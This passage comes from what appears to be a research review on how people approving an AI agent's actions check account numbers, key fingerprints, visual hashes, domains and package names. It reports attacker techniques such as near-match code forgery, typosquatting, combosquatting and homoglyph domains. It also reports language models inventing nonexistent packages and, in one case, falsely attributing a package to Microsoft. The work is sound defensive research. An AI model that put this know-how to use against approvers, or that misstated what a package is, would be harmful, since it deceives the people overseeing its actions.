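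This comparison experiment most resembles the work of the firm's approver, who also has records to get through and a check that interrupts the work. Cranor concludes that "no fingerprints performed very well," even though the accountants had something to compare with and were clearly told to do so.

Outside experiments, many people never compare the codes at all. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) cites a study by Schröder and colleagues in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify a contact's key in Signal. Gutmann asked two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, about checks on the fingerprints of the servers they logged in to. Staff couldn't recall anyone ever checking one through a separate channel.

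### Longer codes are harder to forge but easier to misread

Published rates of missed attacks for codes shown only as digits range from zero to 44%. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* lists the earlier rates. In a 2009 study by Kainda and colleagues, 30 people compared six-digit codes and accepted no wrong ones, though with so few people the true rate could still be several per cent. Dechand's participants missed 6% at 34 digits, and Tan's missed 35% at 48. The York researchers also tested three lengths, with one group of five digits wrong each time. The last two rows below show how many tries an attacker needs on the half of the code they can replace.

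| | 20 digits | 40 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs accepted | 13.2% | 30.9% | 43.5% |
| Identical pairs rejected | 0.9% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tries for a perfect forgery | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^30 |
| Tries with one group left wrong | 10^5 | 10^15 | 10^25 |

The rise in false acceptances was significant between 20 and 60 digits, but not between neighbouring lengths. False rejections stayed rare and showed no significant change. The York researchers excluded 22 of the 184 people who finished, for misjudging at least one pair of completely different codes. A firm can't remove its careless approvers from its results, so its error rates might be higher than the study's.

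Length can't be the whole explanation, since people missed fewer attacks on Dechand's 34-digit codes than on York's 20-digit ones. How much of the code is wrong also matters. A reader who checks only three groups at random would miss 25% of attacks on a 20-digit York code, where one of the four groups is wrong, and 75% on a 60-digit code, where one of the twelve is wrong. Dechand's code had nine groups and about ten wrong digits, which must fall in at least three groups, so the same reader would miss at most 24%.

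Real readers don't pick groups at random, and the measured rates are all lower than these. But the order is correct, with Dechand's codes the safest and York's longest codes the least safe. Differences in how often attacks appeared and how hard people tried probably explain some of the remaining gap.

The table also shows that a longer code is harder to forge exactly, but can make a near match easier to miss. A perfect forgery of a 60-digit code takes 10^30 tries. Leaving five digits wrong cuts the work by a factor of 100,000, and the result still fools people 43.5% of the time. Signal and WhatsApp repeat their fingerprint calculation 5,200 times, which makes each try 5,200 times slower. Their designers wanted forging a code to take about 2^112 computations. Because a near match so often works, the York researchers estimate that it takes about 2^96.

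Shorter codes are not necessarily safer. Going from 20 digits to 60 roughly triples the share of people who accept a near match, but it multiplies the attacker's work by 10^20. 2^96 computations are still far more than a thief after $2,150 could perform. With 20 digits, an attacker needs only 10 billion tries to make a perfect forgery, which even the most careful reader can't catch.

A code short enough for people to read accurately can still give some protection if an attacker can't keep guessing. Hsiao and colleagues recommend protocols in which each side commits to its data before seeing the other side's. An attacker then gets only one guess, which has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a six-digit code.

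None of this helps with text that an attacker can choose freely, such as an email address or a file name. Making that text longer gives the approver more to read without making a near-duplicate any harder to create.

### Grouping the characters and reading them aloud

Dechand's second experiment, with 400 people, tested hexadecimal codes in groups of two to eight characters and with no spaces. Going by the paper's counts, the share of attacks people missed ranged from 6.1% with groups of three (14 misses) to 10.1% with groups of seven (24 misses), and no layout differed significantly from groups of four. Each layout was tested with only about 230 attacks, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real benefit of a few percentage points.

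Grouping did affect speed, with a median time of about 10.3 seconds for groups of three and 13.6 for groups of eight. Showing Alder Paper's account number as three groups of four digits will probably save approvers a little time, but there isn't good evidence that it will help them catch more wrong digits.

The approver could also ring Alder Paper and ask someone there to read the number out. This gets the reference from somewhere the agent can't alter, provided that the phone number is right. *Investigation of the Security and Usability of Visual and Verbal Public Key* (Livsey, 2023) compared checking by eye with checking by ear, for both words and digits. People wrongly rejected more matching codes by ear and preferred to check by eye. They were good at spotting attacks either way, and Livsey was surprised to find no difference in security. The first experiment had only two attacks for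 each method and the later ones had five, so a small difference might not have shown up. On this evidence, the main drawback of a phone call is that the approver will sometimes doubt a correct number and have to ask again.

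## Comparing codes shown as images

A visual hash is a picture that a program draws from data for people to use as a fingerprint. The bits of the data, or more often of an ordinary fingerprint of the data, determine what the program draws. As with other fingerprints, a small change to the data should change the whole picture. If a program drew Alder Paper's real account number and the one with the swapped digits, the two pictures should look unrelated, so an approver could notice the difference without studying the middle digits.

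Some cryptocurrency wallets already draw a picture, called a blockie, for each payment address, according to *AuthSC* (2020), a paper on linking websites to Ethereum addresses. In the experiments on visual hashes, people mostly checked keys, website certificates or votes, and none of the experiments tested approvals of an agent's actions.

### Why pictures are quick to compare

The idea goes back to *Hash Visualization* (1999), in which Perrig and Song argued that people are slow and unreliable with meaningless strings but very good at identifying shapes, patterns and colours. To compare two long codes, a person reads a few characters, remembers them, finds the same place in the other code and goes back for the next few. Comparing two small pictures takes much less remembering and searching.

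Blanchard, Selker and colleagues (2026), in *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation*, reduced the memory work without using visual hashes. They laid one string over the other, in red and blue and a few pixels apart, so that a mismatched character looks malformed. In two online experiments with 178 volunteers, people compared 15-character strings more than twice as fast when they were overlaid than when they were side by side, and the average error rate fell from 12.4% to 6.5%. Overlaying five-character strings saved little or no time. Even when the strings were overlaid, people got 31% of short paragraphs wrong.

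Blanchard and colleagues have bank transfers in mind as one use, and Alder Paper's twelve-digit number falls between two of the lengths they tested. But the approver would still need a reference to lay over the number on the screen.

Comparing pictures isn't faster than comparing very short codes. In a study by Hsiao and colleagues, participants took 3.4 seconds to compare an easy pair of five-character Base32 codes and 4.8 seconds for an easy pair of abstract pictures.

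### How many random art pictures people can tell apart

Speed is of little use if different codes give pictures that look alike. The distinguishable capacity of a design is the number of its pictures that people can tell apart, measured in bits. It can't exceed the number of bits that go into the drawing, and it may be much lower, since two drawings can differ in ways people don't notice. With a capacity of n bits, an attacker needs about 2^n tries to find a picture that passes for the real one.

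Perrig and Song's own design, random art, has a large gap between the two numbers. The input seeds a random number generator, which builds a formula from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The formula converts each point's position in the picture into amounts of red, green and blue. A formula that copied the horizontal position into all three colours would draw a smooth grey gradient. The formulas in the paper's examples nest operations up to about twelve levels deep and draw abstract patterns.

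Different formulas can produce the same picture. Swapping the two halves of a sum changes the formula but not the picture, and part of a formula may apply only to a strip narrower than one pixel, so it doesn't show. Perrig and Song therefore couldn't prove that lookalikes are hard to find. They suggested generating random pictures and counting how many it takes before people see a repeat.

Hsiao and colleagues did something similar in an appendix. They generated 3,709 random art pictures and used a program to rate how different each pair looked. They then inspected the 50 most similar pairs themselves and found that four pictures repeated an earlier one.

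The estimate assumes that people can tell k pictures apart and that each is equally likely. N random pictures form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in k of looking the same, so the expected number of repeats is about N²/(2k). If r repeats turn up, k is therefore about N²/(2r). With N = 3,709 and r = 4, this gives 13.76 million divided by 8, or about 1.7 million pictures, which is 2 to the power 20.7. Hsiao and colleagues report 2 to the power 21.7 because they divided by 4 in the last step, where their formula requires 8. Either way, people can distinguish only about 21 or 22 bits, far fewer than the 160 that went in.

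This is a loose estimate. The researchers checked only the pairs the program had picked out, so they may have missed repeats, which would make the true capacity smaller. The assumption that all pictures are equally likely also looks wrong. The four repeats came from two groups of three lookalikes. If 1.7 million pictures were equally likely, the chance of finding even one such group among 3,709 would be about 0.3%. Some pictures must appear far more often than others, and those would be much easier for an attacker to match. Perrig and Song had already warned that the assumption doesn't really hold for random art.

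### Flags, identicons and the OpenSSH picture

The capacity of simpler drawings is easier to reason about. Flag, by Ellison and Dohrmann, has four stripes, each in one of 64 colours, which makes 24 bits. It was the design on which participants in Hsiao and colleagues' study did worst with hard pairs, but the wrong flags differed by only one step in one stripe's colour. If people could reliably tell only eight of the 64 colours apart, Flag's capacity would be 12 bits, and an attacker would need about 4,000 tries.

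T-Flag uses eight blocks and only eight colours, so it also carries 24 bits. Its designers chose colours that people with red-green colour-blindness can tell apart and that still look distinct on screens with different contrast. Flag Extension has four blocks, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Participants did much better with both, missing 15% and 12% of the hard pairs, but neither design has an obvious way to carry more bits. That would require more blocks or finer differences, and people would take longer and make more mistakes.

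In 2008, OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, added an experimental feature that draws a key's fingerprint as a picture. Each pair of bits in the fingerprint moves a marker one step diagonally around a small grid, and the character in each square shows how often the marker visited it. Different routes can visit the same squares equally often, so different keys can give the same picture. *Class RandomArt*, the documentation for software from the privacy network I2P that draws pictures this way, says that a different picture means a different key but adds, "If the picture looks the same, you still know nothing."

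The picture's purpose isn't entirely clear either. Cipriani (2017), in *ssh key fingerprints identicons and ascii art*, contrasts it with identicons, small pictures that help people tell many items apart. OpenSSH announced the picture as easy to recall and useful for rejecting changed keys. Hsiao and colleagues left it out of their study because its makers intended people to remember it rather than compare it side by side.

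In a mailing-list message, *Let's run a usability study (was Useability of public-key fingerprints)*, Thomas (2014) reports Nicholas Wilson's criticism of identicons. Wilson, who had looked into visual hashes, thought that an average person could distinguish at most 2^20 polygon pictures, and that an attacker could easily make a key whose picture had roughly the same polygons and colours. These were informal judgements, but his figure is close to the estimate for random art.

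*Determining the Effective Entropy of A Visual Hash System* used a more direct method, a game in which people compared very similar pictures or codes. Fractals had the highest capacity, ahead of flags, T-Flags, identicons and hexadecimal codes.

### CLPS and its 60 bits

Olembo, Kilian and colleagues (2013), in *Developing and Testing a Visual Hash Scheme*, wanted to exceed the roughly 30 bits they considered the limit of earlier pictures. Their design, CLPS, shows four objects in a row, each with one of 32 shapes, one of eight colours and one of four fill patterns. The objects encode 40 bits and four Base32 characters add another 20, so a third of the 60 bits is text.

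In the first version of this design, each object could also be in an upper or a lower position. Eleven of 16 participants didn't notice when objects moved down. The researchers tried a dividing line across the picture, but it didn't help enough, so they dropped the positions.

Thirty people then compared 25 pairs of CLPS pictures, one above the other, and were right 97% of the time. Five pairs were obviously different, ten were slightly different and ten were identical. Olembo and colleagues counted the last two kinds as hard. People took 3.8 seconds on the hard pairs, while another group comparing 12-character Base32 codes took 6.1. Accuracy on the 20 hard pairs was 96.6%, but that figure includes the identical pairs. If all the mistakes were on the slightly different pairs, people missed nearly 7% of those.

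Results were much worse in more realistic tests. In one, 30 people checked website certificates by comparing a picture on screen with one in a printed letter from a bank, shop or social network. They accepted all the identical pairs but missed 21.4% of the slight differences. Fifteen people made errors when the lines in a pattern changed from vertical to horizontal, and 12 made errors with colours. Another 45 people saw a picture, answered a distracting question such as which ice cream they liked best, and then judged whether a second picture matched the first. Their accuracy on hard pairs was 73.4%. The researchers concluded that they couldn't yet recommend CLPS for the online voting system they had in mind.

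These error rates don't mean an attacker would succeed a quarter of the time, because the near-duplicates in the tests are very hard to produce. Only 12 other CLPS pictures differ from a given one in a single object's pattern, and finding any of them would take about 2^56 tries. An attack would be easier if people ignored a whole feature. Someone who never looks at the patterns still checks 52 bits, but someone who looks only at the shapes checks 20, which an attacker can match in about a million tries. The experiments didn't measure how much of the picture people use, so the 60-bit input size is only an upper limit on the capacity.

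In *Developing and testing SCoP*, Olembo, Kilian and colleagues (2014) describe what seems to be much the same scheme under another name, and they report the same 60 bits and 97%. They call the side-by-side test unrealistic because it showed both pictures on one screen at the same size, and they consider the scheme more promising for direct comparison than for recall.

### Vash and the details people don't see

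Vash is open-source software that draws a form of random art. It builds each picture from a tree of operations of 17 kinds, such as ellipses and flowers. Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar (2020), in *Human Distinguishable Visual Key Fingerprints*, chose it as the benchmark to outperform, although they report that people in Tan's experiment missed 12% of attacks on Vash and 10% on the OpenSSH picture.

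The researchers first tested whether people notice small changes in a Vash picture. They built trees of 15, 20, 40 or 60 operations, picked one operation in each, and changed one of its settings by a sixteenth, an eighth or a quarter of the setting's range. Ten people judged each of the 120 resulting pairs. They reliably saw the difference only in the pictures with 15 operations, and only when the setting had changed by a quarter. Of 10,000 random Vash pictures, 99.98% had more than 15 operations.

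The experiment shows that much of the detail in a Vash picture is invisible to people and adds nothing to its capacity. It does not show that an attacker can engineer a lookalike for 99.98% of Vash pictures, as the researchers conclude. They changed the tree directly, which an attacker can't do. Vash uses the input only to start a random number generator, so an attacker who changes the input gets a completely new tree.

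Their second test is more useful for judging the risk. A program compared all 50 million pairs among 10,000 random Vash pictures and flagged 150 pairs as likely to look the same. People confirmed 24 of them. The formula Hsiao and colleagues used gives 10,000²/48, or about 2.1 million (2²¹), distinguishable pictures, which is close to the corrected estimate for random art. An attacker would need about two million tries to find a lookalike, so Vash is unsafe against anyone who can generate keys freely.

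### How CEAL learns to draw

All the designs so far follow drawing rules that a person wrote, and the designers could only find out afterwards what people failed to see. Azimpourkivi and colleagues built visibility into the process of designing their system, CEAL. It draws small landscapes of mountains, sea and forest, because earlier research found that people notice changes more easily in natural-looking images.

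The first component is a classifier that predicts whether people would see two pictures as the same. It builds on Inception.v1, an older image-recognition network trained on 1.2 million photographs. The researchers recruited 500 online workers to judge 558 pairs of pictures, and added about 26,000 automatically generated and labelled pairs.

The second component is the generator, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture. It learned from two signals. One came from a network trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from 150,000 real landscape photographs, which pushed the generator towards realism. The other came from the perception classifier. The researchers designated half of the 512 numbers as major settings, and training rewarded the generator when flipping any one of them made the classifier label the picture as different. The other half only helped to make the picture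 realistic, and changing them was supposed to have no visible effect.

Even after training, flipping only a few major settings could still produce a lookalike. The researchers generated a million pairs of pictures for each number of flips and found that the pictures were consistently different when more than 30 major settings changed. They then used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to messages so that any two differ in many places. CEAL's code turns a 123-bit fingerprint into 255 bits, and any two results differ in at least 39 places, so changing one bit of the fingerprint flips at least 39 major settings.

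A laptop took 2.3 seconds to draw a picture. People took an average of 2.7 seconds to compare suspected CEAL lookalikes and 3.0 seconds to compare Vash ones. But the medians appear to have been 1.8 seconds for CEAL and 1.4 for Vash, so CEAL wasn't clearly quicker to compare.

### Testing the claim for CEAL

Nobody could look at hundreds of millions of pairs, so a second version of the perception classifier searched for possible lookalikes, and people judged only those.

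| Test | Pairs | Flagged | Judged identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints differing in one bit | 123 million | 121 | 2 |
| Fingerprints differing in 1 to 123 bits | 123 million | 1,473 | 23 |
| All pairs among 10,000 random pictures | 50 million | 6 | 0 |
| 39 major settings flipped | 1 million | 194 | 0 |
| 43 major settings flipped | 1 million | 124 | 0 |

The flagged pairs add up to 1,918, the same number of pairs from the final generator that people judged, apart from attention checks. So no one looked for lookalikes among the pairs the classifier had passed, and Azimpourkivi and colleagues acknowledge that they must have missed some.

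The classifier's error rates give an idea of how many. Of the pairs that people had labelled as looking the same, it passed 20% as different. On two batches of pictures that looked like random noise, it passed 5% and 31%. The 20% comes from a small sample. Slides by Azimpourkivi and colleagues list 112 human-labelled test pairs, of which about 48 would have looked identical to people. That makes roughly ten mistakes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 12% and 34%.

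The classifier's miss rate could be much higher than that among the final pictures. The generator had learned to make pictures that one classifier labelled as different, and the classifier that later searched for lookalikes used the same trained network except for the last layer. If both mistook the same kinds of lookalikes for different pictures, training could have pushed the generator towards making them, and the search would have missed them. If the miss rate was instead the same for the final pictures, it would hardly matter, because the two confirmed cases would become two or three.

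People who compared images from an earlier, smaller version of CEAL saw a difference in all 200 pairs with 15 flipped settings. No classifier had filtered these pairs, so the result is some evidence against a large blind spot. It makes a lookalike rate above about 1.5% unlikely for that version, but an attacker who can make millions of tries could find a lookalike even if the rate were far lower.

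The one-bit test is also easier than it sounds. Finding a key whose fingerprint differs from the victim's in only one of 123 bits would take about 2 to the power 116 tries. The researchers compare this to the 2 to the power 60 tries that Tan and colleagues assumed, but it is far more. A real attacker would instead generate huge numbers of unrelated keys and have a program pick the closest picture. The closest the study comes to this is its test of 10,000 random pictures.

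That test found no lookalikes, compared with 24 for Vash. If the classifier missed nothing, the result implies a capacity of at least about 17 million pictures, or 24 bits. Azimpourkivi and colleagues claim 123 bits, but this is the length of the input. Their tests are too small to rule out that one random pair in a billion looks the same, and at that rate an attacker would need only about a billion tries, however long the input.

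They also compare CEAL's success rate for attackers, at most 0.0002%, with Tan's 12% for Vash. These figures measure different things. Tan's is the share of people fooled by an attack picture chosen for its similarity, while CEAL's is the share of targets for which the test found any lookalike. CEAL's judges knew they were doing a security check, and a pair counted as a lookalike only if a majority of at least three people called it identical. A pair that fooled one person in three therefore counted as a success for CEAL, even though an approver usually decides alone.

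No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests with newer image models, though one would be valuable. A better model of perception would help an attacker find lookalikes that the 2020 classifier missed, and help a designer train a better generator. Azimpourkivi and colleagues found that their generator held up against a classifier somewhat better at spotting lookalikes than the one used to train it, but they caution that they can't generalise from this. CEAL is a promising design, but its capacity will remain unknown until someone repeats the test and also shows people a sample of unflagged pairs.

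### What a picture can do for an approver

As with short codes, low capacity is a serious weakness only when an attacker can keep trying. A thief with one bank account gets only one picture, and so does an agent that has miscopied a number. Even at 21 bits, the chance that the wrong picture would look like Alder Paper's is about one in two million. A 21-bit picture wouldn't be enough by itself for cryptocurrency addresses, but if the user checked both the picture and the address's first and last characters, an attacker would need about two million times as much work as to match those characters alone.

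But matching pictures show only that two pieces of data are probably the same, not what the action does, whom it pays or whether $2,150 is the right amount. When the pictures differ, they don't show why. Alder Paper may have changed banks, or the agent may have swapped two digits, and the approver would have to check the numbers to find out.

The approver also needs a reference picture. The accounting software could draw one from the account number it has stored, but not for a supplier the firm has never paid. Last month's picture can serve as a reference if it was drawn from the account number alone, but not if it was drawn from the whole payment order, because the date and amount change each time.

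People are poor at comparing images from memory. Perrig and Song hoped that people would recognise a picture they had seen before, perhaps in a television advertisement, but CLPS did badly after a single distracting question. In the message from Thomas, Wilson also doubted that people remember much detail from pictures. He preferred words, which people can also write down.

Some approvers can't use pictures. A screen reader can read an account number to a blind person, but it can't convey whether two abstract patterns match. Colour-blind people may miss differences between shades in Flag. Azimpourkivi and colleagues suspect that the online workers in their experiments had fewer vision problems than the general public, so published error rates may be too low even for people who can see the pictures. Most designs are also hard to check by telephone. The approver could describe the coloured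 blocks of a T-Flag to someone at Alder Paper, but Hsiao and colleagues doubt that anyone could accurately describe a random art picture.

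## Lookalike domain and package names

Action summaries are full of names, which an approver can read out over the telephone more easily than they can describe a picture. A domain name, such as `paypal.com`, identifies the website that an agent will visit. A package name identifies ready-made software that an agent will download and run. Packages come from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

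An attacker can choose a name, unlike a fingerprint, and the approver usually has only memory to check it against. People can mistype a name or misread it, as when they take `paypa1` for `paypal`. They can also read every letter correctly and still confuse two plausible names. A programmer may know that PyPI has a package for the network tool nmap but not whether it is called `python-nmap` or `nmap-python`. IQT's *Bewear Python typosquatting is about more than typos*, an analysis of attacks on PyPI from 2017 to 2020, concludes that attackers exploit this confusion as well as misspelling.

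Much of the research on lookalike names began with typing errors, but an approver doesn't type the name. Mistyping matters only if the user or the agent did it earlier. The approver's own mistakes will be misreading the name or confusing it with another.

### How many lookalike domains exist

For *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (2015), Agten, Joosen and colleagues visited lookalike domains of the 500 most popular websites every day from April to October 2013. They generated the names from five kinds of typing error, such as leaving out a letter or swapping two. Of the 28,179 possible names, 17,172 led to a working address at least once. They found malicious lookalikes for 477 of the 500 sites, but the owners of only 156 sites had registered any lookalikes as protection.

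The researchers counted a lookalike as malicious even if its page only showed advertisements or offered the name for sale. Three banks on the list had 131 malicious lookalikes between them, but the researchers found no pages imitating those banks to steal passwords. The counts measure attempts to profit from typing errors, not how often someone reads a lookalike and takes it for the real name. Counting visitors wouldn't help much either, because people who mistyped an address may never have read what they typed.

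A larger study, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017), covers names that an approver could more easily confuse. These domains combine a trademark with other words, such as "youtube-live", a practice called combosquatting. The study searched 468 billion DNS records and found 2.7 million such domains for 268 popular US trademarks. Combosquatting was about 100 times as common as typosquatting.

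These figures also count only how many such names exist, but they suggest that checking the spelling isn't enough. The trademark in "youtube-live" is spelled correctly, so an approver would have to know whether YouTube owns that name.

A domain name can also look like a file name. *Unpacking .zip* (2026) points out that some domain endings are also file endings, such as .py for Python programs and .sh for scripts. Google opened .zip to public registration in 2023. If `report.zip` appears in an action summary without a label, an approver could reasonably mistake a website for a file.

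### How attackers imitate package names

Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, collected 1,232 documented attacks that used confusing package names and sorted them into 13 categories, most of which involve more than typing errors. But one campaign against Ruby's package registry accounted for 722 of the attacks, all of which changed only hyphens and similar separators, so the totals reflect how active a few attackers were more than how well each technique works.

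The researchers then wrote automatic rules for 11 of the categories and ran them on npm, which had about 1.8 million packages. They compared popular packages (at least 15,000 downloads a week) with less popular ones. The rules flagged 360,333 pairs of names.

The researchers asked 64 people with software development experience to rate a sample of these name pairs from 1 to 6 for how likely they were to misremember or mistype one name as the other. In the table, a pair is "potentially confusing" if at least two of its three raters gave it 4 or more, and "highly confusing" if all three gave it 5 or more. The ratings are for random pairs that each rule flagged on npm, not for the examples shown. The attack counts come from the researchers' tests of their rules.

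| Change to the name | Example | Past attacks | Potentially confusing | Highly confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional spelling | colorama, colourama | 2 | 81% | 38% |
| Reordered words | python-nmap, nmap-python | 8 | 79% | 10% |
| Different grammar | serialize, serializes | 8 | 74% | 18% |
| Separators | active-support, activesupport | 741 | 56% | 7.7% |
| Missing owner's prefix | @cicada/render, cicada-render | 208 | 52% | 4.8% |
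| Added word | dateutil, python3-dateutil | 30 | 44% | 2.5% |
| Lookalike letters | django, diango | 8 | 39% | 6.5% |
| Similar meaning | bz2file, bzip | 5 | 31% | 0% |
| Removed part | urllib3, urllib | 11 | 29% | 1.3% |
| Similar sound | uglify-js, uglyfi.js | 4 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Unrelated word swapped in | discord.js, discord.app | 4 | 21% | 0% |

Reordered words worried people much more than lookalike letters did. This makes sense for names people recall from memory, since `nmap-python` is as plausible as `python-nmap`, while `diango` is clearly wrong once someone notices the letter. The rule for lookalike letters was also loose enough to treat m and n as alike, which may have lowered its score.

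Participants saw both names and predicted their own mistakes, which people may do badly, so the ratings aren't error rates. An approver who sees only `nmap-python` might do worse than these figures suggest, or might stop and look it up.

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, 2025) covers six registries and reports that 13.3% of real package confusion attacks were stealthy at first. An approver who checks what such a package does today may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

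### Package names that language models invent

An agent can also propose a wrong name even when no attacker has misled it. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who learns of such a name can register it. The installation fails if the name is unregistered, but once an attacker has registered it, the agent installs the attacker's software.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues released one of the first large studies of packages invented by language models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that they gave 16 open and closed models about 40,000 programming questions and collected over a million package recommendations. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), this study and another show that invented packages are common and that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

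*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives later rates for eight models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. On average, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python had counted as invented because they aren't in the registry. Rates fell with model size, from 47.9% to 27.6% in the Qwen family and from 38.2% to 18.4% in the Gemma family.

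How a user phrases a request also affects whether a model invents a package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural inventions, which a model produces unprompted, from induced ones, in which the user asks for a package that doesn't exist and the model responds as if it did. *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026) describes an induced case in which a user on a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent npm package for loading settings, and 16 of 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example and a security tip.

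These rates may be far too high for the agents people use now. The models named in the two 2026 studies aren't the ones behind Claude Code or Codex, and some were tiny by current standards. An agent can also look a package up before proposing to install it. But a lookup only shows that the name exists, which is also true of a name an attacker has registered.

Invented names are hard for an approver to check because there may be no correct name to compare them with. The model can also invent a reason to trust the package. In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate of invention, but it still attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. If a model writes the plain-English part of an action summary, a claim like that could appear beside the command.

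Package addresses have the same problem. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) looked at Go packages, which programmers often identify by web address. More than half of the GitHub addresses that the models generated were invented. The domain was real and only the rest of the address was wrong, so an approver who checked only the domain would have missed the error.

### How well people read web addresses

Web addresses are hard to read because the part that identifies the owner is often in the middle. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, give the example `bank.com.acct.balanc.es`. It begins with a familiar name but belongs to whoever registered `balanc.es`. The owner of a domain can put any words in front of it, including another company's name.

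The researchers showed 94 online workers up to 19 web addresses each, with no other context, and asked them to type the name of the website behind each one. About a third of the addresses were real ones from well-known organisations, and the rest were misleading in various ways. Calling a misleading address untrustworthy also counted as a correct answer.

| Address | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
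| Real | 93.0% |
| Misspelled name | 69.8% |
| Lookalike letters from another alphabet | 52.7% |
| Familiar name after the slash | 39.8% |
| "Secure" added to a familiar name | 36.2% |
| Familiar name placed before the real domain | 31.1% |
| Long string of words before the real domain | 25.8% |

Participants did best with misspellings and much worse when the familiar name was spelled correctly but in the wrong place. 73% usually answered with the name of an organisation, and only 16% usually gave the domain. When asked to mark the important parts of a complicated address, people marked the beginning more often than the end. People who compare fingerprints also look most at the start, but an attacker can write anything at the start of an address.

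People correctly identified 40% of the misleading addresses, though 97% said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address. Their answers to a standard questionnaire about security habits didn't significantly predict how well they did.

This experiment resembles an approval more closely than comparing two codes does, since participants saw one item and relied on memory. Its rates still shouldn't be applied directly to approvals. Approvers might do better, because checking whether a site is the intended one may be easier than working out whose site it is, and because they often know their own suppliers. But they might also do worse, since the participants were concentrating only on addresses.

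### Highlighting the domain

Browsers show the domain in black and the rest of the address in grey to help users spot false addresses. Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, showed 22 people 16 web pages with this highlighting. Half the pages were perfect copies of real pages at false addresses. Participants first judged the pages however they liked, then judged them again after the researchers told them to look at the address bar.

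Lin and colleagues had no group without highlighting, so they couldn't tell whether highlighting helped. Xiong, Proctor and colleagues included such a group in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?* (2017). They tested 320 people online and 32 students in a laboratory, using different pages before and after the instruction. The table shows how often people rated false pages as safe. Lin's figures are shares of page ratings, while Xiong's are shares of people whose average rating over several pages was safe.

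| Study | Highlighting | Free to judge | Told to look at the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Yes | 57% | 44% |
| Xiong, online | Yes | 47.8% | 30.4% |
| Xiong, online | No | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| Xiong, laboratory | Yes | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Xiong, laboratory | No | 68.7% | 18.8% |

Highlighting the domain name made no significant difference in either of Xiong's experiments. All four comparisons slightly favoured it, so it may have a benefit too small for the studies to detect. Telling participants to look at the address made more difference, but they had always done the task without that instruction first, so some of the improvement could be practice.

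In laboratory eye-tracking tests, people looked more at a domain when it was highlighted, but many still misjudged the page, apparently because they didn't know what the domain meant. Lin and colleagues saw the same thing. One participant noticed the digit 1 in `paypa1` but still rated the page as trustworthy because the site was familiar.

A short approval prompt has no convincing copy of a bank's page to distract the approver from the address, so it may have some of the same effect as the instruction. This is an inference, though, and nearly a third of the online participants still rated false pages as safe after the researchers told them where to look.

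Reynolds and colleagues gave some participants a wider set of browser aids, including highlighting and decoding of disguised characters. These participants identified 61.1% of addresses correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the test treated 1,723 answers from only 94 people as independent, so even this small gain is uncertain.

### Company names in the address bar

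If people think in terms of organisations, showing the organisation's name seems better. Browsers used to do this for websites whose owners had proved their legal identity to a certificate company. In January 2019, Google hid these names from 1% of Chrome users and compared that group with another 1% who still saw them. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports the results, which cover millions of installations in each group.

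Showing the name changed almost nothing. People submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to these sites with the name showing and 43.49% without it, and accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.5% and 55.9% of the time, respectively. The only clear difference was that people opened the site details box more often when they saw the name, but many of those clicks may have been accidental.

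This experiment used genuine websites and removed a true name, so it shows that people don't notice when a reassuring sign is missing, but not whether they would notice a wrong company name. In a related survey, the researchers changed only the country code next to the company's name on a login page. No more than 8% of American participants in any group mentioned the odd code, and it made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

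Thompson and colleagues also surveyed over 1,000 people about a Google login page at a suspicious address, testing several designs meant to draw attention to the domain. No design worked significantly better than another. They recommend active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user, over small signs of safety that people have to look for. A "verified supplier" badge in an approval prompt would probably have the same weakness as the company names, because approvers would have to notice when it was missing.

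### Letters from other alphabets

Even a careful approver can't tell some near-duplicates apart. The Cyrillic letter а looks the same as the Latin a in most fonts, but a computer treats them as different characters, so swapping one for the other in a domain name gives a different domain. The renderer has to make the difference visible.

Browsers show suspicious names in punycode, a coded form that starts with "xn--" and uses only basic letters, digits and hyphens. According to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, Chrome does this when, for example, a name mixes Latin with Cyrillic or Greek letters or contains invisible characters. Chrome also computes a "skeleton" of each name by removing accents and replacing each character with a standard lookalike. If the skeleton matches that of a very popular domain, Chrome shows the punycode.

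Chrome can't show every foreign letter this way, because many of its billions of users read addresses in other scripts. A name written entirely in Cyrillic may be an ordinary Russian word or an imitation of an English one. Chrome allows some of these names under endings that host many Cyrillic domains, such as .ru, but not under .com.

*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) tested these defences with over 9,000 cases across five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions from January 2015 to April 2020. Every browser let some lookalikes through, and Chrome had relaxed some of its rules over time. In a separate test with people, the lookalikes that got past the browsers were still highly deceptive.

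The browsers have changed since then, so those results don't measure today's gaps, but the browsers' rules still differ. Punycoder, a site about these domain names, describes Chrome's system as the most elaborate among the major browsers.

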